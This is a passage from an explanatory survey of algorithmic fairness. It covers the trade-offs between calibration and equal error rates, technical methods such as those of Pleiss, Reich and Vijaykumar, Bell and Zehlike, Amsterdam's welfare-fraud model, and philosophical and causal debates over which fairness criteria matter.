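They tested the identity on COMPAS data and three other datasets. They trained four kinds of model on more and more features, recalibrated each one, and found that the measured total stayed close to the predicted one. Because the identity is algebraic, only estimation error could make the two differ. Their second experiment is more informative. They ran methods from two popular fairness software packages and found that methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget.

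In the same experiment, they also penalized a model for giving different average scores to Black and white defendants who reoffended. As the penalty grew, that gap shrank, but miscalibration rose and the gap among defendants who did not reoffend reversed direction. On some other datasets, both gaps shrank.

### Withholding information at random

A developer who insists on calibration can compromise only on balance, by letting errors differ between the groups. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked whether the developer can still choose which people bear that difference. They kept the scores calibrated in both groups and equalized one measure of error between them, such as the average score of people with a negative outcome or a weighted sum of both kinds of error.

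Their method makes predictions worse for the group that has the lower cost. It picks some members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because a random sample of a group with a 50% base rate has a 50% base rate too. The share of people to pick is

(cost in the other group − cost in this group) ÷ (cost if everyone in this group got the base rate − cost in this group)

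Suppose a new hiring test gives good applicants an average calibrated score of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2, with the usual base rates of 50% and 20%. These averages fall short of a perfect score by 0.2 and 0.4. If everyone in group 1 got a score of 0.5, the group's base rate, the shortfall there would be 0.5. To raise group 1's shortfall to 0.4, the employer must discard the results of (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ (0.5 − 0.2), or two thirds, of its applicants and give them 0.5 instead. Good applicants then average 0.6 in both groups.

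Nobody in group 2 gets a better score. Among applicants who would fail, the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in group 1 and stays at 0.1 in group 2, so closing one gap between the groups has tripled the other, from 0.1 to 0.3.

Sometimes even this is impossible. With the test that gives scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, good applicants from group 2 average only 0.43. Good applicants from group 1 would still do better than that if everyone in their group were given a score of 0.5, and no calibrated score can give them an average below 0.5.

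Pleiss and colleagues met the same obstacle in the COMPAS data. To match the average score of Black defendants who did not reoffend, they would have needed scores for white defendants that were worse than giving every white defendant the group's base rate. In census data, they could equalize the error of underestimating men's and women's incomes, but the gap in the opposite error widened. The method required little sacrifice only in a heart disease dataset, because the weighted errors for middle-aged people and seniors were nearly equal to begin with.

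"On Fairness and Calibration" (Pleiss et al., 2017) equalizes one error cost between groups while keeping scores calibrated, by discarding the information about randomly chosen members of the better-off group. The paper proves that no other calibrated method could do better, assuming that the developer cannot improve the scores of the worse-off group. It also proves that equalizing two different error costs while keeping calibration requires perfect prediction. The paper finds its own solution unsatisfactory and suggests that it might be best to choose either calibration or equal error rates. It is hard to see how a hospital or court could justify discarding a patient's or defendant's information at random.

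### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration within groups only of the score, and equal error rates only of the decisions based on it. Rule 1 has already shown that this is possible at some cutoffs.

Suppose the decision maker says yes to everyone whose score is at least t. A set of decisions with equal error rates can come from a calibrated score if, in every group,

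PPV ≥ t and FOR < t

The condition is sufficient because the developer can use just two scores in each group, giving the group's PPV to everyone who should get a yes and its FOR to everyone else. These scores are calibrated and fall on the right sides of the cutoff. The condition is necessary because the average outcome among people who score at least t on a calibrated scale can't be below t. Rule 1 meets the condition for any cutoff above 20% and up to 50%, since 20% of the people it rejects from group 1 would succeed and 50% of the people it hires from group 2 succeed.

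Reich and Vijaykumar turn this into a two-stage algorithm. It first finds the shared error rates with the lowest expected loss, using the overlapping regions of Hardt and colleagues and excluding any pair of rates that fails the condition. It then looks for the most accurate calibrated score that produces those rates, which may involve randomly moving some people to a different score.

They applied this to COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54 and removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender, using a US survey with more than 1,800 features to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The lender treated a default as ten times as bad as turning away someone who would have paid, so it lent only to people with a score above about 0.9. In this simulation they equalized only the true positive rates.

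| Score | Lender's loss | TPR: more / less educated | FPR: more / less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all features | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% |
| Calibrated, equal TPRs | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% |
| Most accurate, without sensitive features | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% |

Requiring equal true positive rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and also requiring calibration did not raise it further. Leaving out sensitive features, a common way to try to make a model fair, raised the loss by 14% and made it harder for creditworthy people in both groups to get loans.

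This is the most useful of the technical solutions, but it works by hiding information from the decision maker. In the hiring example, the best shared rates for the calibrated test were a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%. The employer could get these rates with a cutoff of 0.5 if a developer reported scores of 0.86 or 0.31 in group 1 and 0.6 or 0.1 in group 2. About 88 applicants from group 1 with a 90% chance of success would then get a score of 0.31, although an employer who saw their original test results would want to hire them.

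The guarantee of equal error rates also holds only at the chosen cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend it to a range of cutoffs, but the scores are then less accurate and a solution exists in fewer cases.

### Allowing small gaps

Few auditors would object if one group's error rate were 20% and another's 21%. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore asked, in *The Possibility of Fairness*, how much easier the criteria are to satisfy if each rate may differ between groups by a few percentage points.

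They started with accuracy, the FPR and the FNR. If each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by d, all three conditions can hold as long as the FPR and the FNR within a group differ by no more than about 2γ ÷ d. As a share of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR, that is

4γ ÷ d − 4γ² ÷ d²

With a tolerance of 5 points, the share is 56% when the base rates are 30 points apart and 100% when they are 10 points apart, so in the second case the conflict disappears. But these shares include rules that are no better than guessing, and equal accuracy is a weak requirement.

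Replacing accuracy with PPV gives the conflict Chouldechova described. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for this case, so they had a computer count the possible combinations of rates in whole percentage points. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions for base rates less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%.

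Chouldechova's identity can be used to construct such a solution for Broward County. Suppose COMPAS kept its results for white defendants, with a PPV of 59%, an FPR of 23% and an FNR of 48%. For Black defendants, a PPV of 64%, an FPR of 28% and an FNR of 52.5% would be consistent with their base rate and within 5 points of the white figures on every measure. But COMPAS would then miss more than half of the Black defendants who reoffend, instead of the 28% it actually missed.

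Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering exams in Ukraine, students in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh, and work, income and travel in the United States. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a group attribute, they asked whether selecting some number of people could make the FPRs, FNRs and PPVs all nearly equal across groups. They found a solution for all but 3 combinations.

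One failure was a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. Solutions were found for predicting long journeys to work in the United States, where base rates differed by up to 21 percentage points between racial groups but were closer to one half. The gap in percentage points is therefore a poor guide to whether a solution can be found, because the identity depends on the ratio of the groups' odds, which is nearly 4 for the German exam and only a little above 2 for the journeys.

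There are two reasons to discount the figure of 29 successes out of 32. First, the computer used the recorded outcomes to choose whom to select, so it showed only that a suitable set of people existed. Training a model to find them in advance is much harder. Second, a tolerance in percentage points is lenient when a rule selects few people. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men had a positive outcome, yet a solution existed when the rule flagged only 5% to 10% of patients. At 5%, the rule would find about 6% of the people at risk, so the groups' TPRs could hardly be many percentage points apart, even though one could easily be double the other.

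Bell and colleagues conclude that scarce resources can make fairness easier to achieve. They get this result partly because they measure gaps as differences instead of ratios. Their work is still a good reason not to treat the theorems as proof that an auditor must check only one criterion, particularly when base rates are close.

### Mixing the criteria

Courts often settle conflicts between rights by partly satisfying each one. In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) wanted an algorithm that could do the same for conflicting fairness criteria, since the law generally prohibits discrimination without specifying which criterion to use.

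Their method creates three adjusted versions of a score. One is calibrated within groups. The other two are meant to give every group the same distribution of scores, one among people with a negative outcome and the other among people with a positive outcome. The user gives each criterion a weight, and the method takes the weighted average of the three scores at each percentile within each group. If the person in the middle of a group would get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 under the three versions, equal weights give her 0.6.

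Zehlike and colleagues tried this on 100,000 simulated loan applicants. The original score greatly overrated one group and underrated the other.

| | FPR: overrated / underrated group | FNR: overrated / underrated group |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 87% / 0% | 0.2% / 99% |
| Equal weights | 56% / 6% | 3% / 45% |

Accuracy rose from 85% to 88%, which was possible only because the original score was badly calibrated. Large gaps remained. Even with all the weight on equal treatment of people with a negative outcome, the false positive rates were 39% and 2%, so the method fell far short of the criterion it was supposed to satisfy.

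It changed almost nothing on COMPAS, where only defendants with scores near the cutoff moved between the low-risk and high-risk categories. Zehlike and colleagues saw no point in turning "random guessing into fair random guessing", so they recommended abandoning COMPAS.

The weights at least make the compromise explicit, just as Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to state their values openly. But choosing weights is as hard as choosing a criterion, and a judge would probably struggle to explain why calibration should count for 40% instead of 50%.

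### Changing the base rates

All of these methods take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, by the political scientists Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty, instead assumes that people can change their behavior in response to the rule used to judge them. This assumption is plausible for outcomes such as paying taxes or complying with a regulation, but not for a medical condition or a past crime.

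In their model, each person chooses whether to comply, and compliance has a personal cost. The stakes are how much better off someone is with a favourable decision than with an unfavourable one. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from the FPR to the TPR, so a person complies if

cost ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

The institution first equalizes the error rates, using a lottery where necessary. It then sets the stakes in each group so that the same share of people comply. Base rates and error rates are now equal across groups, so the groups have identical confusion tables and every criterion based on those tables holds.

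The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences in different groups. Penn and Patty give three examples in which the cost of complying is normally distributed in each group, and people with negative costs would comply anyway.

| Average cost (standard deviation) | Comply without incentives | Stakes that equalize compliance | Comply with these stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | Zero for the first group, positive for the second | 50% |
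| 0 (2) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | Equal and positive | 84% |
| 0 (2) and −1 (1) | 50% and 84% | Equal and negative | 16% |

In the first case, compliance is harder throughout the second group, so equal stakes can never produce equal compliance. To equalise compliance under rule 1's error rates, a favourable decision would have to be worth 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 units to the second group and nothing to the first. In the second case, strong incentives for everyone bring both groups to the same high level of compliance, and nothing has to be given up. In the third case, equal stakes work only if the institution punishes compliance, which would make no sense for a tax office.

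Governments already vary some consequences, such as fines that depend on income. Varying them by race would be much harder to defend, and it would require knowing each group's compliance costs, which people have reasons to misreport. The model is most useful for identifying situations like the second case, where better incentives for everyone would remove the conflict.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

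Amsterdam tried to put some of this research into practice with Smart Check, a model it built to pick out welfare applications that deserved further investigation. The city wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the attempt in June 2025.

The first version failed this test because it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers then reweighted the training data, a method related to the one Kamiran and Calders had proposed. This largely closed the gap in the developers' tests.

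The city then ran a pilot on real applications, and the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and Amsterdam ended the project in late 2023.

The city was trying to equalize only one kind of error, so the theorems don't explain this failure. A correction fitted to past cases equalizes error rates only for people like those in the past cases, and new applicants may differ. The poor accuracy was a separate and probably more decisive problem, because wrongful investigations are hard to justify, even when they are spread perfectly equally, if the model finds no more errors than the staff already did.

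## Whether each criterion is a requirement of fairness

The impossibility theorems create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all of the conflicting criteria. If it requires calibration but not equal error rates, or the reverse, a decision maker can be fair by meeting the required one.

The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't settle which criterion fairness requires. Northpointe compared defendants with the same score, while ProPublica compared defendants who later behaved in the same way, and both could claim to apply the principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman complains that writers on algorithmic fairness rarely explain what they think fairness requires, so they often talk past one another. Some critics doubt that the theorems are about fairness. Ben Green and Lily Hu wrote in 2018 that it is "mistaking the map for the territory"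 to call a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness.

### Individual merit and group shares

Hunter and Schmidt made an early attempt to connect the statistical models to ethics. In 1976 they described three incompatible positions on how to select people:

- Unqualified individualism: choose the people with the best predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex.
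- Qualified individualism: choose the people with the best predicted performance, but refuse to use race or sex even if this makes predictions worse.
- Quotas: give each group a fair share of the places, such as its share of the population.

In the earlier college example, group 2 earns better grades than the common regression line predicts. An applicant from group 2 with an SAT score of 470 has an expected grade of 2.55, while an applicant from group 1 with a score of 510 has an expected grade of 2.35. An unqualified individualist would admit the applicant from group 2. A qualified individualist, who ignores group, would prefer the applicant who scored 510. A supporter of quotas would first ask how many places each group should have.

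Cleary's definition fits unqualified individualism best, because a college can correct the bias she described by using each group's own regression line. Thorndike's model works more like a quota, since it ties each group's share of the places to its share of the people who would succeed. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Thorndike as accepting in 1974 that "one's value system is deeply involved" in judging whether a use of a test is fair. His point helps explain why researchers could not settle the dispute with statistics, but it doesn't show which position is right.

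### Whether measured differences are real

Some disagreements about fairness are partly about facts. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as ability or perseverance, from the measurements used in their place, such as a test score or a survey answer. It defines a decision process as fair if people who are similar in those qualities get similar decisions. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so a decision maker has to assume something about them.

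One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measured differences between people are close to the real ones. Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues defined it, works well under this assumption. If measurement distorts the distance between two people by at most 0.05, and the decision rule distorts it by at most another 0.05, the distance between their decisions exceeds the real distance between them by at most 0.1.

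The other assumption, "we're all equal," is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real qualities, so a large measured gap must come from biased measurement. Friedler and colleagues proved that statistical parity guarantees non-discrimination under this assumption. Parity can treat equally able people differently if the measurements are accurate, and individual fairness can pass on the bias if they are biased.

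A gap in average test scores between two groups may be partly real and partly due to bias in the test. Suppose group 1 really is 20 points ahead of group 2 on average, but a biased test shows a gap of 50. Using the raw scores underrates group 2 by 30 points relative to group 1, while removing the whole gap overrates it by 20. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap is real.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral choice. A college may accept that applicants differ at 18 but refuse to hold their schooling against them. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who thinks people should be held responsible for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. On this view, people who agree about all the measurements may still disagree about the age at which institutions should stop compensating for bad luck.

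This explains disputes over statistical parity better than it explains the COMPAS dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe both accepted rearrest as the outcome.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden tested the criteria by looking for a predictor that is obviously fair and checking which of them it violates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), everyone gets a biased coin at random and then goes to room A or room B, also at random. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

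Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Nearly everything else differs:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
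| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
| FPR ÷ FNR | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The argument has four steps:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, a perfectly fair predictor can't violate it.
2. This predictor is perfectly fair. It uses only the label, which is the relevant fact and has nothing to do with the room, and no other predictor would do as well.
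3. It violates the criterion in every row of the table.
4. Fairness therefore requires none of those criteria.

Calibration within groups is the only criterion that Hedden's example does not rule out as a requirement of fairness. People with a score of 0.75 have a 75% chance of heads in either room. Hedden thinks fairness probably requires calibration within groups, because otherwise the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. He allows that the weaker criterion of sufficiency may be enough in place of calibration, and that fairness may have other requirements that we can't detect by comparing predictions with outcomes.

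The gaps are a case of inframarginality. Room A's coins are mostly further from 0.5, so they are easier to predict.

Hedden anticipates the objection that predicting a coin toss can't be unfair because it harms nobody. He replies that we could add prizes that depend on the predictions, and the predictor would still not treat anyone differently because of their room. He also anticipates the objection that real people don't get their traits by lottery. In reply, he imagines assigning real people, such as borrowers, to the two rooms at random. Past injustice may have shaped their finances, but a calibrated predictor would still not be unfair to them on the basis of their room. He agrees that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression, but one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't always necessary for fairness.

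The argument shows that fairness doesn't always require equal error rates. It is less helpful for judging real gaps, because the gaps in the example arise by chance from random assignment. If each room held thousands of people, random assignment would make the rooms almost identical and the gaps would nearly vanish. Gaps between thousands of Black and white defendants therefore need another explanation, which may involve injustice. Hedden accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, but the coin example doesn't show how strong that evidence is.

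### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply in which Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness criteria. The label on a person's coin describes that particular coin, whereas a credit score depends on how other people with similar records behaved.

This difference alone doesn't show that the criteria are requirements of fairness. Suppose the coins were labeled only with the name of the mint that made them, and the predictor used the record of other coins from that mint. The same gaps could appear, and it is still hard to see how the predictor would be unfair to either room. The difference may instead support another complaint, that nobody should be treated worse because of what other people did.

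Other philosophers think we can't judge a predictor without considering the society around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. The coin example doesn't refute this view, since nobody could improve the predictions for room B. By this standard, the bank that scored people only by zip code was unfair, because using credit histories would have helped creditworthy applicants in both groups. This seems a better standard than equal accuracy, though people will disagree about how much worse predictions for others can reasonably become.

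### How a decision maker balances mistakes

In 2020, Hellman argued for looking at error rates when assessing fairness. She reasoned that a court has to decide how many people it is willing to jail unnecessarily to stop one person from reoffending, and that it should strike the same balance for every group. She therefore compared the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. She also argued that predictive accuracy mainly concerns what we should believe about people, while fairness in these cases concerns how we treat them.

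In the original COMPAS data, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate was 45% ÷ 28% = 1.6 for Black defendants and 23% ÷ 48% = 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if the tool's designers, or the officials who used it, worried more about missing reoffenders when the defendants were Black.

But the ratio can differ even when a judge weighs mistakes the same way in both groups. The judge in the earlier example detained everyone whose risk was above 25%, yet the ratio was 40% ÷ 20% = 2 in group 1 and 14% ÷ 50% = 0.3 in group 2. Hellman recognized that base rates affect the ratio, so she treats a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King, who argued in 2025 that fairness means caring equally about each group, also treat a difference only as evidence of unfairness. Hedden's example therefore doesn't refute either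 view.

In 2021 Robert Long went further and argued that false positive rates don't measure fairness at all. A defendant can fairly demand that the court weigh the risk and harm of wrongly jailing her as heavily as it would for anyone else. But her group's false positive rate depends on who else belongs to the group, and that has no bearing on how the court weighed her case.

Equal concern can require unequal thresholds if the same mistake does more harm in one group. Suppose detaining someone who would have reoffended does 3 units of good. Detaining someone who would not have reoffended does 1 unit of harm in group 1, but 2 units in group 2, whose members are more likely to lose their jobs as a result. The court should then detain people above a risk of 25% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. These thresholds won't generally equalize error rates between the groups.

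Long seems right about what a false positive rate measures, but unequal error rates can still reveal a disadvantage. David Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble find that hard to prove. He calls this "evidentiary unfairness". The calibrated hiring test had this effect on good applicants from group 2, who got the top score much less often than those from group 1. The best remedy would be a test that gives good applicants a better chance to show their ability.

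### Whether fairness requires calibration

Loi and Heitz argue that fairness requires calibration between groups only in some cases. They treat unfairness as a kind of wrongful discrimination, which involves treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group. Whether miscalibration amounts to this depends on how people use the scores.

Suppose an online tool estimates students' chances of passing a course, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance for men but only 50% for women. Women who trust the tool may choose courses they are more likely to fail than they think. But an admissions office that knows about the error can correct for it by using separate cutoffs, so that women are not disadvantaged. Loi and Heitz contrast a recommendation system that harms one group through miscalibrated scores with a decision maker who uses such scores without making either group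 worse off.

Part of their disagreement with Hedden is that he asks whether a predictor itself treats people differently because of their group, while they ask whether using it makes anyone worse off because of their group.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. For example, few employers who require a degree have checked whether graduates from different groups perform equally well, and few people would call the requirement biased for that reason alone.

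Lily Hu challenged the claim that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. A score that is calibrated by sex can still mean different things for younger and older women. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all of them. Multicalibration therefore reduces the problem but can't remove it. Benjamin Eva answers that we usually care only about socially significant groups, such as those defined by race and sex. This is reasonable in practice, but it means calibration gives a score the same meaning only across the groups someone has chosen to compare.

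Calibration can also require a predictor to use group membership. Hedden imagines coins without labels, where every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for every coin in room A and 0.3 for every coin in room B. If fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring group membership, Hedden would keep calibration. This is the position Hunter and Schmidt call unqualified individualism. A qualified individualist would give up calibration instead.

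The case for calibration is strongest when someone publishes a score as a probability and expects others to rely on it.

### Fair predictions and fair allocations

Fabian Beigang argued in 2022 that the search for a single criterion conflates the fairness of predictions with the fairness of decisions. A prediction should be accurate, and it can be unfair if it contains systematic errors about one group. A decision allocates something, such as loans or jail time, and it can be unfair if it violates principles of distributive justice, even when every prediction is sound. If Beigang is right, a criterion for scores and a criterion for decisions may address different problems, and a conflict between them need not show that either is wrong.

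Hedden also wants to separate the two problems. He compares a risk score to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate risk score and change the thresholds, or a government could tackle the causes of the difference in risk. But he admits such remedies may be politically impossible, and a company selling a risk tool usually can't order them. He thinks there is good reason in some of these cases to change or abandon a predictor even though it is fair.

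In 2023 Beigang proposed another way around the theorems: comparing only people who match in every respect except their group. In the example with the judge, one could match 200 people at 40% risk and 500 at 10% risk from each group. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 21% and a PPV of 40%, because the matched groups have the same base rate. It is difficult to decide what to match on. If discrimination caused one group's low incomes, matching people by income removes part of what that group may be complaining about.

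### Two causal stories with the same data

Nearly all the group criteria use only the score or decision, the outcome and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they ignore how the score was produced. Their two lending scenarios show that such criteria can miss an important difference.

In the test story, applicants take a work test with a high, middle or low result. In both groups, 40% of those who would succeed get a high result, 50% a middle one and 10% a low one. For those who would fail, the shares are 10%, 50% and 40%. The employer also takes group into account, because the base rate of success is 50% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The employer therefore gives a high result a score of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, a middle result 0.5 and 0.2, and a low result 0.2 and 0.06.

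In the training story, the employer judges applicants only by their level of training and ignores their group. Applicants at the four levels of training have success rates of 80%, 50%, 20% and about 6%. Members of group 1 have had better training on average.

Both stories can produce exactly the same data:

| Score | Group 1: applicants | Would succeed | Group 2: applicants | Would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
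| 0.8 | 250 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 160 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 340 | 20 |

The scores are calibrated within both groups, apart from rounding. They fail error-rate parity, since a cutoff of 0.5 selects 90% of the good applicants in group 1 and 40% of those in group 2. An auditor with only these data couldn't tell which story is true, however many applicants there were. Yet only the employer in the test story gives people in group 2 lower scores than people in group 1 with the same test result.

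Equalizing the error rates would also require opposite changes in the two stories. In the test story, the employer only has to stop using group membership and rely on the test result. In the training story, it has to start using group membership, so that someone from group 2 with a 50% chance of success is treated the same as someone from group 1 with an 80% chance.

Hunter and Schmidt warned in 1976 that attempts to define the fair use of tests were bound to fail without causal analysis. The example supports their warning, as do the pay discrimination cases in which two explanations fitted the same data.

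### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) built causes into the definition itself in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. For someone with features x from group g, the requirement is

P(S = s with G set to 1 | x, g) = P(S = s with G set to 2 | x, g)

for every score s. "Setting" G means changing the person's group and everything that depends on it, while leaving the rest alone.

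Applying this definition requires a structural causal model. As *The Fairness Field Guide* explains, such a model contains background variables, which are determined outside the model, and equations that calculate each of the other variables from its causes. Suppose a person's years of training equal their motivation score in group 2 and their motivation score plus 2 in group 1. An applicant from group 2 with three years of training must have a motivation score of 3, so she would have had five years of training if she had been in group 1. A score based on training is therefore unfair to her by this definition, while a score based only on motivation is fair.

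Counterfactual fairness rules out the scores in the test story, where group directly affects the score. It also rules out those in the training story if a person's group affects how much training she gets. Telling the two stories apart requires a narrower measure. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes one, the direct effect, which is how much the score changes when group changes and all other variables stay fixed. In the test story, changing the group of a group 1 applicant with a high test result lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5. In the training story, the direct effect is zero.

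Researchers can also measure the effect of group membership along chosen causal paths. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) use this approach to interpret US discrimination law. They connect disparate treatment with a direct causal link from group to outcome, and disparate impact with any causal path between them, direct or indirect. Someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable. If women earn less because they work in different occupations, people who agree on every causal effect may still disagree about whether a lender should consider their lower income.

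The causal equations are also hard to verify. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so the applicant's five years of training are inferred. If belonging to group 1 added one year for half of the people and three years for the other half, the average effect would still be two years, but her figure would be four or six years, not five.

A deeper objection is that it may make no sense to change someone's race or sex while leaving the rest of her life intact. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a model that learns to rate programmers with mathematics degrees more highly. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, they argue, studying mathematics is part of what being a man means in that society, so a model that uses the degree is also using sex. If so, neither matching men and women by degree nor holding the degree fixed in a counterfactual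 would isolate sex.

Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can study the signals of race and sex instead. For example, an experimenter can send employers the same application under a man's name and a woman's name. This is a good way to test how an employer reacts to a name, but it can't show what degree the applicant would have chosen if she had grown up as a man.
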